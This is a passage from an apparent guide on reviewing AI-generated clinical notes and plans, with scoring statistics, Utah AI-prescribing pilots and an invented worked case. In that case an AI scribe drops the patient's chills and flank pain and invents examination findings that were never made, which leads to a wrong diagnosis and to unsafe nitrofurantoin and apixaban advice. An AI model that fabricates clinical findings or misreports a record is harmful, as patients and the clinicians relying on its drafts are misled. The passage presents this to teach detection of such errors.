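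Some of those flags may be false alarms, and the software may also miss errors. If the few facts on which physicians disagreed with the software were all errors it missed, about two false facts per summary went unflagged. So a reviewer should still read drug doses that the software didn't flag.

A draft can also show its reasoning instead of its sources. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no help. A list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

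The explanation may have helped the radiologists less than this suggests. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but its first choice was right in only 65% when it produced a list, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also got more accurate advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians improved least with LLM explanations, although the differences between formats weren't statistically significant. A chain of reasoning is most useful when the reviewer can compare each step with the patient's record. For example, a reviewer can check "Her kidney function is normal, so the full dose is safe" in seconds.

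### Scoring instruments

A clinician using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) rates a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a total between 9 and 45. The note should be up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. Hospitals and researchers use the instrument and adapted versions of it to compare AI-generated notes with human-written ones.

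A high PDQI-9 total can hide a dangerous error. A note that names the wrong drug but is otherwise excellent might get 2 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other eight items, a total of 42. A correct but slightly clumsy note that gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for each of the other items totals only 37. An organisation that uses the PDQI-9 to approve a product should therefore set a minimum score for accuracy as well as for the total.

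The separate qualities work better as a checklist. A reviewer who checks whether a summary is up to date may notice the old heart scan. Checking whether a plan is internally consistent may reveal a daily dose that doesn't match the hourly rate, as in the chatbot's advice on meropenem.

Clinicians often disagree about such ratings. Kappa, the measure of agreement that Wu and colleagues used for NOHARM's graders, allows for chance as follows:

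$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often the raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians each accept 90 of 100 drafts and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.44. Raw agreement can therefore be high mostly because both clinicians accept nearly every draft.

Reviewers tend to agree more on narrow questions. When three dermatologists in Xu and colleagues' study scored AI explanations from 1 to 5, kappa was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for how informative the explanations were. Agreement was 0.78 among the NOHARM physicians, who judged whether a plan contained a particular action. Everett and colleagues' graders also agreed closely using a detailed 19-point marking scheme, but they had to reconcile any scores more than two points apart. The studies used different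 statistics, so the comparison is approximate, but reviewers will probably answer "Does the plan say when she should return?" more consistently than "How thorough is the plan?"

One clinician's total score is an imprecise measure of one note's quality. If the typical error in a single rating is 3 points, a score of 38 is compatible with a true value from about 32 to 44. Averaging the scores of four independent raters halves the error, and averaging over hundreds of notes can make a comparison between two products useful. These instruments are therefore better suited to choosing and monitoring software than to deciding whether to sign a draft.

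Averaging reviewers' scores can also hide the most useful information. If one clinician gives a note 5 for accuracy and another gives it 2, the second may have found an error that the first missed. With an average of 3.5, the note would look mediocre, but asking the second clinician which sentence was wrong might reveal that the note lists a drug the patient never took.

### How much review a draft needs

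No clinic can apply every method to every draft, so the effort spent on reviewing a draft has to depend on the harm a mistake would cause. The severity of the harm matters most, followed by whether it is reversible and whether anyone would notice it in time.

Utah is testing this principle in a Nolla Health pilot in which an AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician review decreases over time. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

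The light final stage is defensible because the likely harms are mild and reversible. The most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. The pilot also excludes many of the people a mistake could hurt most. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the exclusions include pregnancy, severe acne and a weakened immune system, and the company must report adverse events within 24 hours. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that those who don't improve go to a clinician.

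A review of 100 patients' plans will probably miss a rare error. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, and about a 39% chance among the first 500. Even if the first 100 reviews find no serious error and the physicians miss nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate may be tolerable for skin irritation, but not for bleeding from a blood thinner.

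Monthly sampling mainly protects future patients. If physicians review a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, any one wrong prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. But if the same fault affects 20 patients in a month, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and the company can then correct the software. Sampling is therefore suitable only for mistakes that can safely go uncorrected for a month.

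Two other Utah pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion, a company that renews psychiatric drugs, to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, which means they may disagree with no more than four. Physicians review these requests before they go to a pharmacy. Legion then needs more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Doctronic, which covers nearly 200 common drugs, needs 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class makes sense because good results with asthma inhalers are weak evidence of how well the AI handles blood pressure tablets.

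A high rate of agreement between physicians and the AI is less reassuring if the physicians see the AI's decision first, because a physician who accepts a wrong renewal counts as agreeing with it. The rate would be more trustworthy if physicians decided some requests without seeing the AI's answer. The seriousness of the disagreements matters too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements by medical risk and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal.

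John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards required of humans. His objection is stronger for drugs with serious risks than for acne creams. The acne pilot is too new to settle the matter, and its results won't show whether the same stages would be safe for other treatments.

Clinicians who review ordinary drafts can match their effort to the stakes in a similar way:

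| Draft | Possible harm | Can someone put it right? | Reasonable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne cream from a short approved list | irritated skin | yes, the patient stops using it | a sample afterwards, once early reviews have gone well |
| Visit note | later clinicians act on a false fact | yes, if someone notices before then | drugs, negative findings and the plan checked against the record before signing |
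| Renewal of a long-term drug | a dose that no longer suits the patient's kidneys | often, if a blood test reveals it in time | recent results and other drugs checked before it goes out |
| Starting or stopping a blood thinner | a major bleed or a stroke | often not | the reviewer's own plan first, then every line and calculation |
| Sending home a patient with chest pain | death from a missed heart attack | no | a full assessment before reading the draft |

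The stakes depend on the patient's problem as well as the treatment. A month of acid-suppressing tablets is a low-risk prescription for most people with heartburn. But if a man's chest pain also comes on when he climbs stairs, a plan that contains only those tablets needs the fullest review.

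## One draft reviewed from start to finish

The patient, the phone call and the draft in this section are invented. The drug labels and guidelines are real.

An 82-year-old woman phones her clinic in the United States. She weighs 52 kg and takes the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, to reduce her risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation. Her last blood test, two months ago, showed a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

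She tells the doctor that for two days it has hurt to pass urine and she has needed to go often. Near the end of the call she adds, "I was shivering all night, and my left side aches, round towards the back." The doctor promises to ring back with a plan. An AI scribe then produces this draft from the recording and the chart:

> History: Woman of 82 with two days of painful, frequent urination. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation. Weight 52 kg, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL.
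>
> Examination: Abdomen soft. No flank tenderness.
>
> Assessment: Uncomplicated cystitis.
>
> Plan: Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for 5 days (first-line treatment; IDSA guideline, 2010 update). Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Drink plenty of fluids.

Cystitis is an infection of the bladder, and the IDSA is the Infectious Diseases Society of America.

### Concerns written down before reading

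Before opening the draft, the doctor takes half a minute to write a note: "Kidney infection? Sepsis? Examine today. Poor kidneys, so check any antibiotic. Apixaban dose?" Sepsis is an infection that has begun to damage other organs, and it can kill within hours or days. A colleague who signs drafts for calls they didn't take would have to read the transcript before writing the same kind of note.

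The draft's diagnosis doesn't match the doctor's, so the diagnosis is the first thing to check. The draft may still be right, since the doctor may have misheard or overreacted.

### Comparing the draft with the call

The doctor looks up each statement of the draft in the record to find fabrications and alterations. To find omissions, the doctor has to read the transcript from the beginning and look for each fact in the draft.

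| Call or chart | Draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Painful, frequent urination for two days | the same | none |
| Shivering all night, aching left side | nothing | omission |
| No examination, because this was a phone call | "Abdomen soft. No flank tenderness." | fabrication |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation | the same | none |
| Weight 52 kg, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL two months ago | the same, without the date | small omission |

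The omission and the fabrication make each other harder to notice. A reader who vaguely remembers a sore side may read "No flank tenderness" and assume that someone pressed on the area and found nothing. If the draft had only left out the pain, the reader might have asked about it.

The draft also gives her creatinine without a date, as though it were today's. The result is two months old, so it shows her kidney function before the infection.

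### Testing the diagnosis against the restored findings

The draft offers a single diagnosis, so the doctor adds the obvious competitors and asks which findings each one explains.

| Diagnosis | Painful, frequent urination | Shivering | Left flank pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystitis | yes | no | no |
| Kidney infection | yes | yes | yes |
| Infected kidney blocked by a stone | often | yes | yes |
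| Bleeding around the kidney | seldom | seldom | yes |

Kidney infection (pyelonephritis) is common and explains all the findings, so it goes first on the list of possible diagnoses. A blocked and infected kidney is rarer but needs urgent drainage. Bleeding is unlikely, but it belongs on the list because the patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor has already questioned the dose.

The word "uncomplicated" is also wrong. According to the review *Urinary Tract Infections*, the IDSA's 2025 definition limits the term to infections that appear confined to the bladder, without signs of illness in the rest of the body. Her age alone would not make the infection complicated. But she has reported chills and flank pain, and *Clinical Characteristics, Microbiological Spectrum, Biomarkers, and Imaging Insights in Acute Pyelonephritis* lists both as signs that an infection has spread beyond the bladder.

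The patient has no thermometer at home, and a normal temperature would not rule out a kidney infection anyway. According to Unbound Medicine's *Pyelonephritis*, older adults with a kidney infection often have no fever. The doctor therefore changes the diagnosis to "suspected kidney infection, not yet examined".

### Two estimates of her kidney function

Both drugs in the plan depend on her kidneys, and two formulas in common use give noticeably different answers. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a woman it is

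$$\text{creatinine clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg} \times 0.85}{72 \times \text{creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

With her figures, that gives

$$\frac{(140 - 82) \times 52 \times 0.85}{72 \times 1.6} = \frac{2563.6}{115.2} \approx 22 \text{ mL/min}$$

Laboratories usually report an eGFR instead, the estimate of filtration that earlier examples used. Many calculate it with the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the equation is

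$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.7}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012$$

For her, this comes to

$$142 \times 0.371 \times 0.601 \times 1.012 \approx 32 \text{ mL/min}/1.73\text{ m}^2$$

Part of the gap comes from her size. The eGFR is scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 m². If she is 157 cm tall, hers is about 1.51 m², and her kidneys filter about 32 × 1.51/1.73, or 28 mL/min. The rest comes from her age. If a woman's weight and creatinine stay the same, her Cockcroft–Gault estimate falls by 42% between the ages of 40 and 82, while her CKD-EPI estimate falls by only 23%.

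Neither formula works well while creatinine is changing. If her creatinine were 2.0 mg/dL today, the estimates would drop to about 18 and 24. Her true kidney function might then be even lower, because creatinine takes time to build up after the kidneys fail. The MHRA's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* advises prescribers to reassess kidney function and doses when the estimates change rapidly.

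The same advice recommends Cockcroft–Gault for patients aged 75 or over and for patients taking apixaban or related blood thinners, because eGFR can overestimate kidney function in older people. MHRA describes an elderly patient who had a serious bleed after a prescriber used eGFR to set the dose of one of these drugs. The patient's creatinine clearance later showed that the dose had been too high.

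A reviewer can't assume that 22 belongs in every rule, because each rule's limit is meant for a particular measure and means something different with another.

### Checking nitrofurantoin

Nitrofurantoin is wrong for her on two grounds. It works in urine but doesn't reach adequate levels in kidney tissue or blood, which is why Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline by Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA)*, call it generally inappropriate for complicated urinary infections.

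The other ground is her poor kidney function. The current US label from the repackager RemedyRepack, *Macrobid (Nitrofurantoin Capsules, USP)(monohydrate/macrocrystals)* (2026), excludes kidney infection and rules the drug out when creatinine clearance is under 60 mL/min. Hers is 22, a level at which the body clears the drug too slowly and the risk of toxicity rises. The prescription would contradict the label even if she had cystitis.

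British advice is looser. In 2014, *Drug Safety Update* lowered the minimum eGFR from 60 to 45 (*Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate*, 2014). Between 30 and 44, it allows a short course with caution, but only for a lower urinary infection with suspected or proven multidrug-resistant bacteria. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service gives the same limits. Her eGFR of 32 falls in this range, so a British reviewer who looked only at the number might approve the prescription. But she has a suspected upper urinary infection, which the 2014 advice also excludes.

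A third limit comes from the Beers Criteria, a US list of drugs that older people should usually avoid. The 2023 edition, as summarised in the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Antimicrobial Agents Included in the American Geriatrics Society’s 2023 Updated Beer’s Criteria*, advises against nitrofurantoin below a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min. Her correct figure of 22 is below the limit, but someone who used her eGFR of 32 instead would conclude that she was above it.

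### Checking apixaban

"Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is faithful to the chart, and comparing the draft with the record would never reveal a problem. The dose is still too high. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban, was last revised in April 2025. For atrial fibrillation it recommends 2.5 mg twice daily when a patient has at least two of three characteristics:

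- age of 80 or more (she is 82)
- weight of 60 kg or less (she weighs 52 kg)
- creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (hers was 1.6)

She meets all three criteria. The rule uses creatinine itself, not either kidney estimate. Her age and weight would be enough even if today's creatinine were normal, so the dose was probably wrong before she fell ill, and the scribe copied someone else's mistake.

The doctor still has to check why she takes the drug. Her chart mentions only atrial fibrillation, but 5 mg could be right if she recently had a clot in the leg or lung, because the same label does not call for a lower dose in poor kidney function when apixaban is used to treat such a clot. Stopping apixaban would be a worse error than leaving the dose alone for a day, since the label's most prominent warning is that stopping early raises the risk of clots. But if the hospital finds active bleeding, she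 must stop taking it.

The answer could differ in other countries. Indonesian dosing text in MIMS reduces the apixaban dose for atrial fibrillation based on a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min alone. The Australian label, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, rules out apixaban below 25 mL/min, so a doctor in Sydney would have to consider a different blood thinner. An LLM may have learned from all of these labels, so a reviewer should check its advice against the one that applies locally.

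| Rule | Measure | Limit | Her value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nitrofurantoin label | creatinine clearance | not under 60 | 22 | do not use |
| UK nitrofurantoin advice | eGFR | not under 45, with a narrow exception from 30 to 44 | 32 | exception doesn't cover her |
| Beers Criteria, nitrofurantoin | creatinine clearance | avoid under 30 | 22 | avoid |
| US apixaban label | age, weight, creatinine | lower dose if two of three apply | all three | 2.5 mg twice daily |
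| Australian apixaban label | creatinine clearance | not under 25 | 22 | do not use |

Interaction software would probably not have flagged this plan, because neither US label lists an interaction between the two drugs. The problem is how well each drug suits the patient.

### What should replace the antibiotic

Trautner and colleagues choose an antibiotic in four steps. They consider how ill the patient is, then the risk of resistant bacteria, then allergies and other personal factors, and finally, only for patients with sepsis, local resistance figures. The doctor can't complete even the first step by phone because nobody has taken the patient's pulse, blood pressure or temperature.

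For patients without sepsis who can take tablets, their guideline prefers a fluoroquinolone, such as ciprofloxacin, or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, lists cefalexin among its first choices and reserves ciprofloxacin for when the others are unsuitable, because fluoroquinolones can cause disabling and lasting side effects. An LLM could quote either guideline correctly, and the drug it recommends could depend on which one it quotes.

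Her kidney function further limits the choice. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for example, needs a lower dose when creatinine clearance is under 30, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services. Relying on her eGFR would again lead to the wrong dose. The doctor deletes nitrofurantoin and leaves the replacement to whoever examines her, because choosing a drug now would mean guessing how ill she is.

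### Actions the draft leaves out

The doctor now goes through the five headings used earlier for finding omissions: tests, drugs, procedures, advice and follow-up.

The first missing test is a urine culture, which identifies the bacteria and the antibiotics that kill them. NICE recommends taking the sample before the first dose, because an antibiotic can stop the bacteria from growing in the laboratory. The label for nitrofurantoin, the drug chosen in the draft, also calls for a culture, and for a second one after treatment. The doctor leaves out the second culture because Trautner and colleagues note that guidelines discourage culturing the urine of someone whose symptoms have gone. Bacteria often remain without doing harm, and treating them doesn't prevent another infection.

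She also needs her creatinine and blood count checked today. The new creatinine will guide the antibiotic dose, and a low blood count would make bleeding more likely.

The draft's drug section lists no painkiller, though paracetamol is suitable. The doctor tells her not to take ibuprofen, because anti-inflammatory painkillers add to the bleeding risk of apixaban and can strain her kidneys.

The most important omission is the examination, which the draft recorded as done although nobody had examined the patient. NICE recommends hospital referral for anyone with signs of a more serious illness such as sepsis, and suggests considering it for people at higher risk of complications. It is a matter of judgement whether shivering reported by phone meets that standard. The doctor decides to send her to hospital today because she is 82, has weak kidneys and has not been examined. Staff there can scan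 the kidney if they suspect a blockage. If she needs a drain, they will want to know when she last took apixaban, because its effect lasts for at least 24 hours.

She also needs to know when to call for help. NICE advises doing so if symptoms get worse at any time or haven't begun to improve within 48 hours of starting the antibiotic, or if she becomes very unwell. Vomiting needs a separate mention because it can be a side effect of the antibiotic or a sign that the infection is getting worse, and either way she may bring up her tablets. Someone also has to read the culture result and change the antibiotic if the bacteria are resistant to it.

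### Checking the cited guideline

The draft cites a real guideline that does recommend nitrofurantoin for five days, but not for patients like this one. UMEM Educational Pearls, a University of Maryland teaching page, summarises the old definition of uncomplicated infection as cystitis in premenopausal, non-pregnant women with no fever, diabetes or urological abnormalities. At 82, the patient was outside that group even without her flank pain. The Hospitalist's *What's New in the 2025 IDSA Updates for Complicated UTIs* also notes that the earlier guidance gave limited direction for older adults.

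The 2025 guideline fits her better, but its support for any one antibiotic is modest. Trautner and colleagues word their recommendations as suggestions and rate the evidence from very low to moderate certainty. They also warn that the trials behind them selected younger patients with few other diseases. Fewer than 1% of patients died in trials that didn't specifically recruit people with resistant bacteria, whereas observational studies of the effects of a wrong first antibiotic have reported mortality above 5%. A redraft that cited the 2025 guideline for "the recommended treatment" would still overstate the certainty of the recommendation, even though the source is right.

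### Correcting the note and discarding the plan

The doctor treats the note and the plan differently. Three edits repair the note: restoring her sentence about shivering and side pain, deleting the examination and dating the creatinine. The plan is beyond repair, because after the corrections only "Drink plenty of fluids" would be left of it. The doctor discards it and writes:

> She has a suspected left kidney infection and has not yet been examined. She should go to hospital today for an examination and a check for sepsis. She needs a urine culture before the first antibiotic dose, but this should not delay treatment if she is septic. She also needs her creatinine and blood count checked today. She should not have nitrofurantoin. The hospital should choose the antibiotic and set the dose for her kidney function. Her apixaban should be reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily from the next dose, unless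 the hospital finds bleeding or plans a procedure. She can take paracetamol for pain, but not ibuprofen. She needs an ambulance if she becomes confused, faint or breathless while waiting. I will ring tomorrow, and I will check the culture result.

If the apixaban dose had been the only error, correcting that number would have been enough, because nothing else in the draft depended on it. A wrong diagnosis affects more of the plan, because the software selected most of the other actions to fit the diagnosis.

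The doctor could also have given the missing sentence to the software and asked for a new draft. A strong current model would probably then suggest a kidney infection. But the new plan would need the same review, and the software might well copy the 5 mg from the chart again. Writing the plan by hand is quicker here. The clinic should report the invented examination to the supplier and keep the recording until someone has looked into it.

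### How one lost sentence spread through the draft

Without the sentence about shivering and side pain, the record describes a woman whose only complaint is painful, frequent urination. In text about such patients, the likely diagnosis is cystitis and the likely treatment is five days of nitrofurantoin. Doctors often treat simple cystitis in younger women without a culture or a follow-up appointment, so their absence from the draft also fits the diagnosis. Each step is plausible given the one before it, so a reviewer who read only the draft would find it consistent.

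Restoring the sentence corrects the diagnosis, the choice of drug, and the omission of a culture and follow-up. The software could also have avoided nitrofurantoin by estimating her creatinine clearance from the age, weight and creatinine in the draft and checking it against the label. The apixaban error came from the chart, so a perfect transcript would not have prevented it.

The draft states its errors as confidently as its facts. Of its nine sentences, four are sound: the three about her history and the one advising fluids. The two examination findings, the diagnosis and the two prescriptions are not. "Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is true, "No flank tenderness" is invented and "Uncomplicated cystitis" is wrong, yet all three are short and unhedged. No sentence sounds unsure, so a reviewer could not have used tone to decide which ones to check. The only citation is attached to the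 less justified of the two prescriptions.

### The procedure

1. Before opening the draft, write down the likeliest diagnosis, the most dangerous one and what has to happen today.
2. Compare the draft with the source record in both directions.
3. Check that the diagnosis explains every abnormal finding in the record.
4. Check each drug and dose against the diagnosis, the patient and the current local label, using the measure of kidney function that the label specifies.
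5. Look for missing tests, drug changes, procedures, advice and follow-up.
6. Open the cited source, and check that it is current and covers this patient.
7. Accept the draft, correct it or discard it. If the diagnosis was wrong, write a new plan.

Only step 1 has had anything close to a direct test, and the studies by Everett and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues gave mixed results. The randomised study at Penda Health indirectly supports step 4, but software did the checking in that study.

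Steps 2, 5 and 6 rest on studies that counted invented facts, missing actions and faulty citations. The studies show that these errors occur, but the claim that a busy clinician will catch them with these steps is a judgement. Steps 3 and 7 are ordinary clinical judgement, and so is the order of the steps. The diagnosis comes before the drugs because there is little point in correcting the dose of an antibiotic if the patient doesn't have the infection it treats.
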